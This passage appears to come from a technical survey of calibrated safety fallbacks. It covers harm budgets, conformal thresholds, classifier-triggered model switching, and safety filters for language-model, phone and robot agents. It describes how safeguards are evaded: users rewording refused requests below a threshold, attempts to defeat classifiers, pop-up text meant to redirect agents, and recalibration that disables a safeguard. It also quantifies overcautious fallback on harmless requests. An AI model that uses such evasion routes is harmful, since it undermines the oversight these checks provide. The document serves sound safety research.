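The likely reason is that many switches here cancelled a test. At a cutoff of 4, testing a healthy patient counts as harm, so when the classifier is confident that a patient is healthy, switching from testing to no action avoids a harm and reduces the loss by 6 points. The average loss fell by 4.7 points per switch, which fits this explanation. Testing also has the smallest worst-case loss, so a baseline with a longer list of plausible diagnoses orders more tests. This would explain why the baseline with the 1% omission rate did more harm than the one with 2%.

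Joshi and colleagues count a switch only when the action changes. In the first row, random mixing had to use the fallback about two-thirds of the time but changed the action on only 22% of images, so the two policies must have agreed on roughly two-thirds of images.

As in the routing experiment, the score's advantage shrinks when meeting the budget requires most of the harm reduction that the fallback can provide. At a cutoff of 2 with the 1% omission rate, using the fallback everywhere would prevent 17 points of harm, and meeting the budget requires preventing 14 of them.

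The score's advantage over random switching is also small when the two policies seldom disagree. Joshi and colleagues reduced the task to two labels, normal and abnormal, and two actions, no action and testing, and defined harm as a mismatch between label and action. The baseline policy was wrong 13% of the time and the fallback 6%. To lower the error rate to 10%, they had to switch to the fallback on 3% of images when using the score and 4% when switching at random. The share of patients tested was 43% with the score and 44% with random switching.

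### How close the switching rule comes to the ideal

Ranking inputs by the true benefit of switching to the fallback keeps as many as possible with the baseline. An operator with a fitted score and a finite calibration set falls short of this maximum. Theorem 4.6 of Joshi and colleagues bounds the shortfall when the fallback is exact-safe and the cases are independent.

Let J\* be the share of inputs that the ideal policy leaves with the baseline. For a large enough calibration set and a good enough score, the share that the actual rule leaves is at least

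J\* − C₄·√(log(4/δ)/n) − C₅/(n + 1) − C₆·ε_Δ

with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set. The two terms containing n come from calibration noise, meaning that the calibration cases put the threshold in a slightly wrong place. They shrink as n grows. The last term comes from errors in the score, and no amount of calibration data reduces it.

For any tolerance u, an input can land on the wrong side of a threshold only if its score is off by more than u or its true benefit is within u of the threshold. So for each u, we add the share of inputs whose score is off by more than u to the largest share whose true benefit lies within u of any single value. ε_Δ is the smallest total over all choices of u.

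The theorem also requires that, near the ideal threshold τ\*, harm changes at a rate of at least C_R as the threshold moves and agreement changes at a rate of at most L_J. The constants are C₄ = √2·L_J/C_R, C₅ = 2·L_J/C_R and C₆ = 1 + L_J/C_R.

Inputs at the threshold each have a probability τ\* of harm, so switching one more percent of inputs averts τ\* percentage points of harm. The ratio L_J/C_R is therefore at least 1/τ\*. If τ\* is 0.3, a threshold that allows 0.3 percentage points less harm than permitted switches about an extra 1% of inputs. If τ\* is 0.03, the same error switches about an extra 10%.

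The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. The term C₄·√(log(4/δ)/n), with τ\* at 0.3 and 95% confidence, is at least 31 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 3 points for 100,000. The Beta distribution from the calibration section gives a more realistic figure. With 999 cases and a 2% budget, true harm has a standard deviation of 0.44 points, which corresponds to about 1.5 points in the switch rate at τ\* = 0.3.

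The score-error term can be pessimistic too. If the score is half the true benefit, it ranks every input correctly and calibration halves the threshold, so the policy is ideal. But ε_Δ would still be large, because it depends on the size of the errors as well as the order of the scores. An operator also can't calculate ε_Δ without knowing the true benefits. In practice, the theorem is useful for diagnosis. If adding calibration cases no longer changes the switch rate, any remaining excess comes from the score.

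Joshi and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data, where a known formula gave the probability of each class, so they could compare the rule directly with the ideal. The baseline was the most likely class according to a logistic regression fitted to 250 cases. At a cutoff of 7, it did harm 23.2% of the time, which exceeded the budget of 18%.

| | Fitted score | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the baseline | 0.896 | 0.914 |
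| Inputs switched | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| Harm | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| Needed switches | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Unnecessary fallback | 4.7% | 3.5% |

The last two rows follow from the formulas above. Averting more harm than the ideal policy did accounts for 0.6 points of the 1.8-point gap in agreement, and additional unnecessary fallback accounts for the other 1.2 points. Even under the ideal policy, about 40% of switches were unnecessary.

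The test was easy because the logistic regression had exactly the right form for the data. A classifier for real images would probably have larger score errors. At cutoffs from 3.5 to 6, where the fallback could do harm, the gap in agreement was again 1.8 points (62.9% against 64.7%), and the average loss was 2.30 against 2.25.

### Capping unnecessary intervention instead of harm

An operator can instead set a limit on unnecessary intervention and accept whatever harm remains. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. Its system checks each token, or piece of a word, as the model writes. The value of a partial response is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues without intervention. If a proposed token would bring the value below a threshold c, the system rejects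 it and draws another.

Suppose first that the system knows the true values, and that the model answers a prompt safely with probability p. At the moment a response's value first falls below c, its chance of ending safely is less than c. Among all responses that ever fall below c, there are therefore at least (1 − c)/c unsafe ones for each safe one. Unsafe responses make up only 1 − p of the total, so the share of safe responses that the filter would disturb is at most

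(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − p)/p).

With a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 11% for a model that is safe 90% of the time. Einbinder and colleagues prove the same bound, averaged over prompts, by a different method.

In practice, a small network estimates the values from the language model's internal activations, and its errors can invalidate the bound. Calibration repairs this. The operator collects n safe responses that the model wrote without the filter and records the lowest estimated value that each one reached. The threshold is the highest c for which

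(number of safe responses that fell below c + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

This applies conformal risk control to safe responses instead of harmful cases. If the safe calibration responses and the next safe response are exchangeable, the probability of disturbing that next response is at most α. This bound holds however bad the value estimates are, but a bad estimator lowers c, which lets more unsafe responses through.

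In one comparison, the rate of unsafe responses fell on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Cap on intervention among safe responses | Unsafe without the filter | Unsafe with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 16% | 6.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 14% | 7.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 24% | 6.5% |

The caps are very loose because Einbinder and colleagues chose them to match the settings of a competing method. This is more tolerable than it looks because an intervention can be as small as replacing one token before the same model continues, which is a much smaller change than handing the whole request to a different model. The same language model also supplied the safety labels for training the value network and judged the final results, so the filter may partly have learned that model's biases.

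Adding random noise to the value estimates, as large as the natural variation in the values, raised the unsafe rate on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.5% to 15% but hardly changed it on HH-RLHF.

### Why an arbitrary score can't guarantee both

The harm bound and the cap on unnecessary switching both hold for any score, but the bound doesn't limit unnecessary switching, and the cap doesn't limit harm. If the score is a random number, switching a share q of inputs catches a share q of the harmful ones and flags the same share of the harmless ones. In the rare-harm example, meeting a harm budget of 0.1% then requires switching 90% of all inputs, including 90% of the harmless ones. If the operator instead caps unnecessary switching at 5% of harmless inputs, the system catches 5% of the harmful ones, and harm falls only from 1% to 0.95%.

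A guarantee that holds for every score must also hold for one that can't distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, so it can combine a harm budget ε with a cap α only if α is at least 1 − ε/p₀. A tighter guarantee depends on how well the score separates the two, which the operator has to demonstrate with data.

An operator can limit both expected harm and unnecessary fallback by calibrating the threshold twice. The harm budget sets the highest acceptable threshold, and the cap on flagged harmless inputs sets the lowest. If the lowest is below the highest, any threshold between them meets both limits. Otherwise, the operator has to give up one of the limits or improve the score. Using the harm threshold whenever the two conflict preserves the bound on expected harm.

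The cap is much easier to calibrate when harm is rare. A sample of 1,000 cases with 1% harm contains about 990 harmless cases, which is plenty to calibrate a 5% cap, but only about 10 harmful ones.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The rare-harm example, with the two normal curves above and a loss of 10 units each time the fallback is used, shows how much different changes could save.

| Change | Inputs switched | Unnecessary fallback | Cost per 100 inputs |
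|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% | 108 |
| A score that flags 5% of harmless inputs instead of 10% | 5.9% | 5.0% | 59 |
| A budget of 0.2% instead of 0.1% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 50 |
| A fallback at half the price | 10.8% | 9.9% | 54 |
| A second check before the fallback | 4.5% | 3.6% | 63 |

Of these changes, only a better score reduces unnecessary switching without allowing more harm or adding another stage. It may require new measurements or more training data, and the operator has to recalibrate afterwards.

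The looser budget is the easiest to introduce, but it doubles the expected harm from 100 to 200 cases per 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of harm, and the operator should decide this before seeing how much money the looser budget would save.

A less disruptive fallback, such as a faster test or a refusal message that tells people where else to get help, reduces the loss from each switch without changing the number of switches. The operator has to repeat the safety check, because the new fallback may no longer be exact-safe.

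The table leaves out collecting more calibration data because it helps little with a bound on average harm, where the threshold already uses nearly the whole budget on average. More data helps much more with a guarantee at 95% confidence. With a budget of 0.1% and 4,999 calibration cases, only one harmful case may stay with the baseline, so average harm is 0.04% and unnecessary fallback is about 21%. With 49,999 cases, 38 may stay, average harm is 0.08%, and unnecessary fallback falls to about 12.5%.

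The second check in the table has a cost of 1 unit. The first score uses a lower threshold that catches 95% of harmful inputs and flags 18% of harmless ones. The check then clears 80% of the flagged harmless inputs and wrongly clears about 5% of the flagged harmful ones. Overall, the system still catches 90% of harmful inputs. It runs the check on 18.7% of inputs, but the higher-cost fallback on only 4.5%.

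*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate option of this kind to sort documents by a question such as whether a review mentions a billing problem. A small language model first reads a few extracted passages. If its confidence is below a first threshold, it reads the whole document. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, the document goes to a large model. In the paper's illustration, the three stages cost 1, 3 and 20 units, so a document costs 1, 4 or 24 units depending on where it stops.

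The two thresholds must be set together, since the first determines which documents reach the second stage. Raising the second threshold can only reduce errors, because the method counts the large model's answer as correct. Raising the first can increase errors, because the small model sometimes gets a document right from the passages but wrong from the full text. He and colleagues therefore fix a grid of threshold pairs in advance. For each value of the first threshold, they apply fixed-sequence testing to the second, and they divide the permitted failure probability among these sequences. The system uses the cheapest pair that passes, or sends everything to the large model if none does.

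Their guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence, limits the cascade's disagreement with the large model, not its errors against the truth.

### An AI provider's published figures

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that it had tuned them cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

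This figure is a switch rate. Anthropic's announcement includes no false-flag rate and no bound on expected harm. Its evidence about harm comes from attempts to defeat the classifiers, including more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty that found no universal way around them.

If fewer than 5% of sessions switch to the fallback policy, unnecessary fallback affects fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of the switches could still be unnecessary. For example, if one session in 1,000 were dangerous and 5% switched, at least 98% of the switched sessions would be harmless.

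An average fallback rate can also hide large differences between users. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* includes independent tests of Fable 5 in which the fallback rate varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer's question "What is protein?" triggered a switch but later received a normal answer.

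Anthropic also reduced the price of a switch. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that moving a conversation to another model normally means paying 1.25 to 2 times the base price for its input. For these switches, Anthropic charged a tenth of the base price. Even with the discount, the user gets a weaker model, possibly for more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers two later models with similar safeguards, a conversation stays with the less capable model after a switch unless the user changes it back. A single false flag can therefore affect many later requests, and the rate of unnecessary fallback per session can differ widely from the rate per request.

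In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about which requests are harmless. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Professional questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also deliberately kept a safety margin, so some requests that were very probably harmless still triggered the fallback.

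The 85% reduction could come from a better score, a higher threshold, or both. If the new classifier catches the same share of dangerous requests as the old one, the whole reduction is in unnecessary fallback, but if it catches fewer, part of the reduction comes from dangerous requests it now misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't publish the share it catches. Running both classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests and publishing both detection rates would show how much of the reduction was achieved without making the system less safe.

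## Applying the rule to systems that act in many steps

When a phone agent taps "Send" or a robot turns left, the next input depends on that action, whereas a router's choice to send a question to a larger model does not change the next question. Harm can therefore build up over a run (one attempt at a task from start to finish), and the fallback has to be safe in whatever situation the earlier actions have created.

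### Step budgets and run budgets

Suppose the probability of harm is at most 1% at each step of a 20-step run. The probability of harm somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the step probabilities, or 20%. If each step's probability is exactly 1%, the probability for the whole run is 20% when harm never occurs more than once in a run, 18.2% when harm occurs independently at each step, and 1% when harm occurs at every step in the same 1% of runs.

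*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) explains that this sum is valid for any chain of calibrated decisions. The slightly lower figure for K steps with error rate α, 1 − (1 − α)^K, is valid only if the error rate stays below α among runs that have had no earlier error, which ordinary calibration doesn't ensure.

To limit harm to 1% per run, the operator could limit each of the 20 steps to 0.05%. This is too cautious when harmful steps tend to occur in the same runs. Li studied a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Auditing both stages on the same inputs gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the sum of the two stages' limits. Combining separate certificates for the two stages with a bound on how often both fail improved on that sum by only 0.6%.

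The operator can instead treat each run as one calibration case. For every logged run of the baseline, let T be the first step at which the baseline does harm, and record the highest score up to and including that step:

M = max(s₁, …, s_T).

Suppose an exact-safe fallback takes over the rest of the run as soon as a score reaches τ. A run that would otherwise be harmful then still suffers harm exactly when M < τ, where M is its highest score up to the harmful step. For example, a run with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 and harm at the third step has an M of 0.4, because a switch at the fourth step would come too late. The loss never decreases as τ rises, so the calibration algorithm works unchanged. With 999 runs and a 2% budget, τ is the 20th-lowest M among the harmful runs. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

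| Calibration case | Budget | Largest chance of harm in a 20-step run | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random step from each run | 1% per step | 20% | 99 |
| One random step from each run | 0.05% per step | 1% | 1,999 |
| Highest score before harm in each run | 1% per run | 1% | 99 |

Suppose each run has 20 steps, and one run in ten contains a single harmful step. The harm rate per step is then 0.5%, so a system with a 1% limit per step never needs to switch to the fallback, and harm occurs in 10% of runs. To meet a 1% limit per run, the system must catch nine in ten harmful runs. But it may also interrupt harmless runs, since each has 20 chances to trigger the fallback. If each step has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the system interrupts about a third of harmless runs.

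The operator can test candidate thresholds on logged baseline runs because the fallback keeps control once it takes over, and until then the run is the same as it would have been under the baseline alone. If the baseline resumes after a switch, the rest of the run may differ from the log, and the interruption itself can do harm. In that case, the operator has to run the complete system at each threshold.

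Several robotics papers also reduce each run to one number, but they bound different errors. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the threshold from the highest smoothed score in each successful run. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, since the calibration data contain no failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes using the highest score as simple but conservative. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) takes the number from the moment in each run that is hardest to detect, so a threshold that detects this moment also detects all the others.

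For agents that retrieve documents and call tools, *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines the step scores into 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T) and accepts a run if the result is low enough. Long runs can therefore score high even when each step scores low. Twenty steps scoring 0.05 each give 0.64, more than a single step scoring 0.60. The paper's bound covers accepted runs that contain a failure at any step, including failures that the final answer doesn't reveal. Blocking a finished run can withhold an answer but can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so the paper adds an alarm that can stop a run early.

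The harm labels also have to reflect the whole run. *DreamGuard* (2026) distinguishes actions that are immediately dangerous from those that look harmless when taken but contribute to a later hazard. If reviewers judge each step in isolation, they will miss the second kind, and the calibrated bound won't cover it.

### Why the backup has to keep the system recoverable

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the car is 30 metres from a wall when the system switches to braking, it is still unharmed, but a crash is already unavoidable. The score therefore has to estimate whether the fallback could still succeed after the proposed action.

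The fallback also has to take the right action. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety policy learned from colour images alone left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. When training also required the model to predict infrared images, the policy lifted the pan every time, even though it still used only the colour camera in operation.

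*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a condition for a backup that works. 𝒯 is a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the backup, such as standing still in a clear space. A state is recoverable if running the backup from it for H steps avoids every failure and ends in 𝒯. C is the set of recoverable states.

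If the system is in C, a backup action keeps it there. Suppose x is recoverable and the backup would take the system from x through x₁, x₂, …, x_H. After the first action, the system is at x₁, and continuing with the backup would take it through x₂, …, x_H and one further state, x_{H+1}. The states up to x_H are safe because x is recoverable, and x_{H+1} is in 𝒯 because x_H is. So x₁ is also recoverable, and the same reasoning applies to every later backup action. This argument requires deterministic dynamics and a backup whose action depends only on the current state.

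A proposed action is a hazard if it leads from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. A system that switches to the backup whenever it rejects an action can leave the recoverable set C only by accepting a hazard. Mootz and colleagues calibrate the threshold on known hazards so that the system accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ. The chance of leaving C in one step is therefore at most δ.

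The guarantee covers a single step. At δ = 2%, adding the bound over a run of 60 actions gives 120%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. About 17% of the logged actions were hazards, and if that rate continued, the chance of leaving C would be about 0.3% per action and at most 20% per run. But the logged actions were chosen at random, not by a planner, and Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

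### How much caution the representation forces

The system in that paper plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. The network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same latent, a safety filter that uses only the latent cannot reject the dangerous action without also rejecting the safe one.

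To measure this effect, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard, it must reject every cell that contains one, so it rejects at least this share of safe actions. It rejects exactly this share if it accepts all the other cells.

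They compared three latents in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The backup was a brake, and in 2,500 checks the ball came to a complete stop and touched nothing afterwards. Each filter used a trained classifier with δ set to 2%.

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
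|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels too | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, and 48% of all runs ended in contact. The filter that used the separate latent kept that success rate and prevented most contacts, although it allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, the rate they were calibrated to, but the other two accepted far more of the hazards caused by the block, which their latents barely represented.

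The overlap is useful for comparing latents, but it doesn't predict a rejection rate. A trained classifier can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell, so the first filter rejected only 30% of safe actions, although its overlap was 96–97%. Smaller cells also reduce the overlap. Increasing the number of latent groups from 100 to 200 lowered it to 84–86% for the planner's latent and 37% for the separate one. The ranking of the two latents stayed the same, but the evidence comes from one maze and one world model.

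### A filter that searches for a way out

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that checks recoverability by simulation at every step. The filter predicts the state after the proposed action and samples N sequences of later actions from there. If at least one sequence is safe, the system executes the proposed action and stores the safest sequence as its backup. Otherwise, it takes the next action from its stored backup.

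Every candidate sequence must end in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as a complete stop, so the system always has a backup to follow. If the filter accepts the first action, an argument much like the one above shows that the system stays safe at every step of the run. The simulated sequences must also be long enough for the system to stop. In one test, the robot needed 10 steps to stop from full speed, and the sequences were 20 steps long. This safety guarantee is much stronger than the one a calibrated threshold offers, but it depends on an exact model of the system's motion.

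The second guarantee limits unnecessary intervention. If more than a fraction ε of the sequences the filter might draw are safe, the chance that all N samples are unsafe is less than (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 10%, drawing 350 samples reduces this chance to less than 1 in 10¹⁶. Park and colleagues use a more cautious formula and draw 757 samples.

The guarantee applies to each intervention and depends on how the filter draws its samples. The filter may rarely sample a safe route even when one exists. In a test with scattered obstacles, a sampler that explored several routes intervened at 4,672 starting positions, while one that concentrated on a single route intervened at 5,730. Both met the same 10% bound. Drawing ten times as many samples reduced these figures by less than 3%, so the choice of sampler mattered more than the number of samples.

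They also tested the filter on 100 simulated road intersections for each number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with it | Cases with an intervention | Interventions where no collision would have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 23 |

The last column is interventions minus prevented collisions. With five vehicles, about 60% of the interventions were unnecessary in hindsight, even though the filter had found no safe continuation among its samples.

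### A robot that may spill rice

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested a calibrated threshold on a physical robot. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as harm. Before each short sequence of movements, a world model estimated the probability of a spill. If that probability reached the threshold, the fallback policy stopped the arm.

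They set the threshold from 50 runs that ended in a spill, using the estimate for the movements that caused the spill. They aimed to miss at most 12% of spills. Each calibration case came from a separate run, and a run ended at the first spill, so the bound in effect covers whole runs with a full bottle.

| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: robot stopped unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
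| Camera | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 14% | 40% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so 14% is consistent with the 12% target. A camera can't show whether an opaque bottle is full, so the calibrated threshold stops the robot in most runs with an empty bottle. Adding a touch sensor halved the unnecessary stops without increasing spills.

Kim and colleagues ended each run when the fallback took over, so they didn't measure whether rice kept flowing from an already tilted bottle. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stopping is safe. For pouring, a fallback that returns the bottle upright would be easier to defend.

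### CORA: blocking actions on a phone

In CORA, the system for phone agents introduced earlier, a vision-language model reads the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Including the action lets the model distinguish a tap on "Cancel" from a tap on "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen. The goal stays fixed throughout the run, and the model treats any on-screen text as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up can't redefine the task.

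Feng and colleagues calibrate the threshold so that the probability of a step being both harmful and executed is at most α. They describe this as a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful, but that share, called the selective risk, can be higher than α. The guarantee also applies to each step, not to the whole run. With a 5% limit per step, the limits for a 20-step run add up to 100%, which is not a useful bound. Keeping each run within a single data split prevents leakage but doesn't make the run's dependent steps exchangeable.

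The second model chooses the response to a blocked action and writes an explanation. It is trained to abort if the user's request is harmful, to ask the user for confirmation if text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and to make the agent reconsider if it has made a mistake. The guarantee assumes that every blocked action is harmless, although a user might approve a harmful one when asked to confirm it.

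CORA's own tests cast doubt on this assumption. In one test, with a threshold of 0.952 and a 5% budget, harmful actions were executed in 2.4% of steps, and 90.0% of all actions were executed. In another test at the same threshold, these figures were 5.7% and 93.3%. Both were 3.3 percentage points higher, which would happen if the second model had released some blocked actions and nearly all of them were harmful. Replacing the second model with simple rules raised harm to 8.8% and execution to 96.6%, which fits the same explanation. The operator should therefore calibrate on the harm that remains after the intervention.

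On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, CORA executed 80% of steps, and 4.4% of all steps were both harmful and executed. For AutoGLM, the agent CORA was built on, the figures were 44% and 3.6%. Feng and colleagues call the first figure the "Goal Achievement Rate", but they define it as the share of steps executed, so it doesn't measure task completion. Some of the published results also conflict with their definitions. For GPT-5, for example, harmful executed steps are reported as a smaller share of executed steps than of all steps, which is impossible.

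On a separate set of 20 harmless tasks, CORA completed 8, AutoGLM 6 and GPT-5 11. The two-task difference between CORA and AutoGLM could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that the safeguard made the agent less capable. The safeguard's false alarm rate varied widely between tests. On 150 other harmless tasks, it called the second model on 0.4% of steps, while on a public safety benchmark it flagged 54% of the safe cases and 76% of the unsafe ones.

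### CASEL: choosing among several interventions

A 20% chance of error matters little for a search that the agent can repeat, but a great deal for a bank transfer. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies the estimated probability of error by the severity of its consequences, scored from 0 to 1. The system can execute an action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, request human approval, or abstain. It chooses the option with the lowest sum of cost and remaining expected harm, and uses a sandbox only for actions it can undo or rehearse.

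In this example, a search and a transfer each have a 20% chance of error. The search has a severity of 0.05, so its expected harm is 0.01. Verification has an overhead of 0.02, which is more than the harm it could prevent, so the system runs the search directly. The transfer has a severity of 0.9, so its expected harm is 0.18. Verification would leave 42% of that harm, for a total of about 0.10 including overhead. Human approval has a higher overhead but would leave only 4% of the harm, for a total of about 0.06, so the system asks for approval.

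CASEL can also bound selective risk, which here means the average severity-weighted harm among directly executed actions. The bound holds with a chosen confidence and uses one step from each calibration run, which avoids CORA's problem with dependent steps. However, it needs a lot of data. With 40,000 calibration runs and 90% confidence, the strictest limit that Zhang and colleagues could certify was 0.014, although the true risk was 0.0035. At that limit, the system executed 62% of actions directly, so the expected harm from those actions in a 20-step run could be as high as 20 × 62% × 0.014 ≈ 0.17 units.

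The main comparison is a simulation with this threshold switched off, so it tests the choice of intervention, not the guarantee. Each method had the same interventions and used the same amount of compute.

| How the system chooses interventions | Runs with a severe error | Actions sent for approval | Runs without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability of error | 14.8% | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| By probability times severity | 5.8% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
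| By lowest total cost (CASEL) | 7.0% | 8.7% | 47.0% |

Taking severity into account produced most of the reduction in severe errors. CASEL's cost calculation mainly reduced the number of approvals, by about 30% compared with the simpler product. These results assume a fixed effectiveness for each intervention. When Zhang and colleagues halved that effectiveness, severe errors under CASEL rose to 21.0% of runs.

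They also tried to control harm over the whole run with a ledger, which adds up the estimated harm of directly executed actions and requires an intervention once the total would exceed a budget. The ledger limits expected harm from those actions if no estimate is too low, but 54% of the estimates were too low. Actual harm exceeded the budget by 10% at one setting and 2% at another. With the same amount of computation, the ledger raised the share of runs with a severe error to 11.8%, because it used interventions on low-risk actions late in the run.

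### What each guarantee covers

An operator could also bound the long-run average rate of harmful steps. Mootz and colleagues mention a safety filter that does this with adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting its settings as outcomes arrive. Harm can still cluster under such a bound. For example, an average of 1% over fifty 20-step runs permits ten harmful steps in one run and none in the other 49. None of the systems below relies on this kind of bound.

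| System | What the guarantee covers | Evidence that the fallback is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Opoku and Banahene | a run | assumed |
| Mootz and colleagues | one step from a recoverable state | proved for deterministic motion, and checked in simulation |
| Park and colleagues | safety for a whole run, and restrictiveness for each intervention | proved if the model of motion is exact |
| Kim and colleagues (rice) | a run that would end in a spill | assumed |
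| CORA | one proposed step | assumed, and doubtful given its own tests |
| CASEL | one directly executed step | assumed, with fixed rates of effectiveness |

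## Keeping the guarantee valid after deployment

The calibrated bound covers a new case only if it is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Joshi and colleagues also define their problem for one fixed joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. After deployment, that distribution can change because different people arrive, because switching affects what happens next, because users learn to get past the threshold, or because the operator updates the baseline. The calibration algorithm can't detect these changes, so the operator has to watch for them.

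### How a 2% threshold comes to allow more than 2%

In the three-group example (70%, 20% and 10% of inputs, with baseline harm of 1%, 5% and 30%), a 2% harm budget lets the baseline policy handle all of groups A and B and a tenth of group C. If group B grows to 40% of inputs, group A shrinks to 50%, and the operator keeps the same threshold, group A contributes 0.5 percentage points of harm, group B 2.0 and group C 0.3, so total harm rises to 2.8%.

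| Change, with the threshold left alone | Harm | Inputs switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 9% |
| Group C doubles to 20% and A shrinks | 2.2% | 18% |
| Group B doubles to 40% and A shrinks | 2.8% | 9% |
| Groups B and C both double and A shrinks | 3.0% | 18% |
| The baseline's harm rate in group A doubles to 2% | 2.7% | 9% |
| A new baseline harms 3%, 5% and 10% of A, B and C | 3.2% | 9% |

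Doubling the number of inputs in the riskiest group adds little harm, because the system already switches to the fallback on nine-tenths of them. An increase in inputs just below the threshold adds more harm and leaves the switch rate at 9%. An operator who watches only the switch rate will miss this increase, but a chart of the scores would show it. When the harm rate in group A doubles, neither the switch rate nor the scores change, so the operator can detect the change only by measuring outcomes.

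When the population changes, expected harm is at most r·ε if each kind of input keeps its harm rate and no kind becomes more than r times as common. For example, if no kind more than doubles in share, a 2% bound rises to at most 4%. An operator who knows the new shares can weight the calibration cases to match them and reset the threshold. With group B at 40%, the system would have to switch all of C and a quarter of B to the fallback, or 20% of inputs instead of 9%.

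In the last row of the table, an update lowers the baseline's overall harm rate from 4.7% to 4.1%, but harm with switching rises from 2% to 3.2% because the improvement is mostly on inputs that the system was already sending to the fallback. The operator should therefore recalibrate before releasing any new baseline. Old X-ray labels can still be used if nobody trained the new baseline or score on them, since a patient's condition doesn't depend on the model.

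Users may also adapt by rewording a refused request until it scores below the threshold. In the example, switching averts 2.7 points of harm. If people successfully reword a third of the requests behind that figure, harm rises to 2.9%. Lowering the threshold then gives more people a reason to reword, so recalibrating once on old requests isn't enough. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) writes the data distribution as 𝒟(λ), because it depends on the threshold λ, and seeks a threshold with low risk under the distribution that this same threshold produces. An operator can move the threshold in small steps and collect new cases after each one.

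Switching to the fallback can change later inputs even when no person reacts to the switch. For example, a car that brakes earlier than it did in its calibration runs will meet traffic in positions that were rare in those runs.

### Missing feedback

When the fallback handles an input, the operator often never learns whether the baseline would have done harm. The X-ray system is an exception, because further tests should reveal the patient's condition. But if a system refuses a request or sends a question to another model, nobody sees the baseline's answer. In those systems, new cases with known baseline outcomes come only from low-scoring inputs.

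Recalibrating only on the cases the system kept can turn the safeguard off. In the three-group example, the system keeps 91% of inputs, and the baseline causes harm in 2.2% of those. A sample of 999 kept cases contains about 22 harmful ones on average. A 2% budget allows at most 19, and about 30% of samples fall within that limit. For those samples, the algorithm sets the threshold to "never switch", and harm returns to 4.7%.

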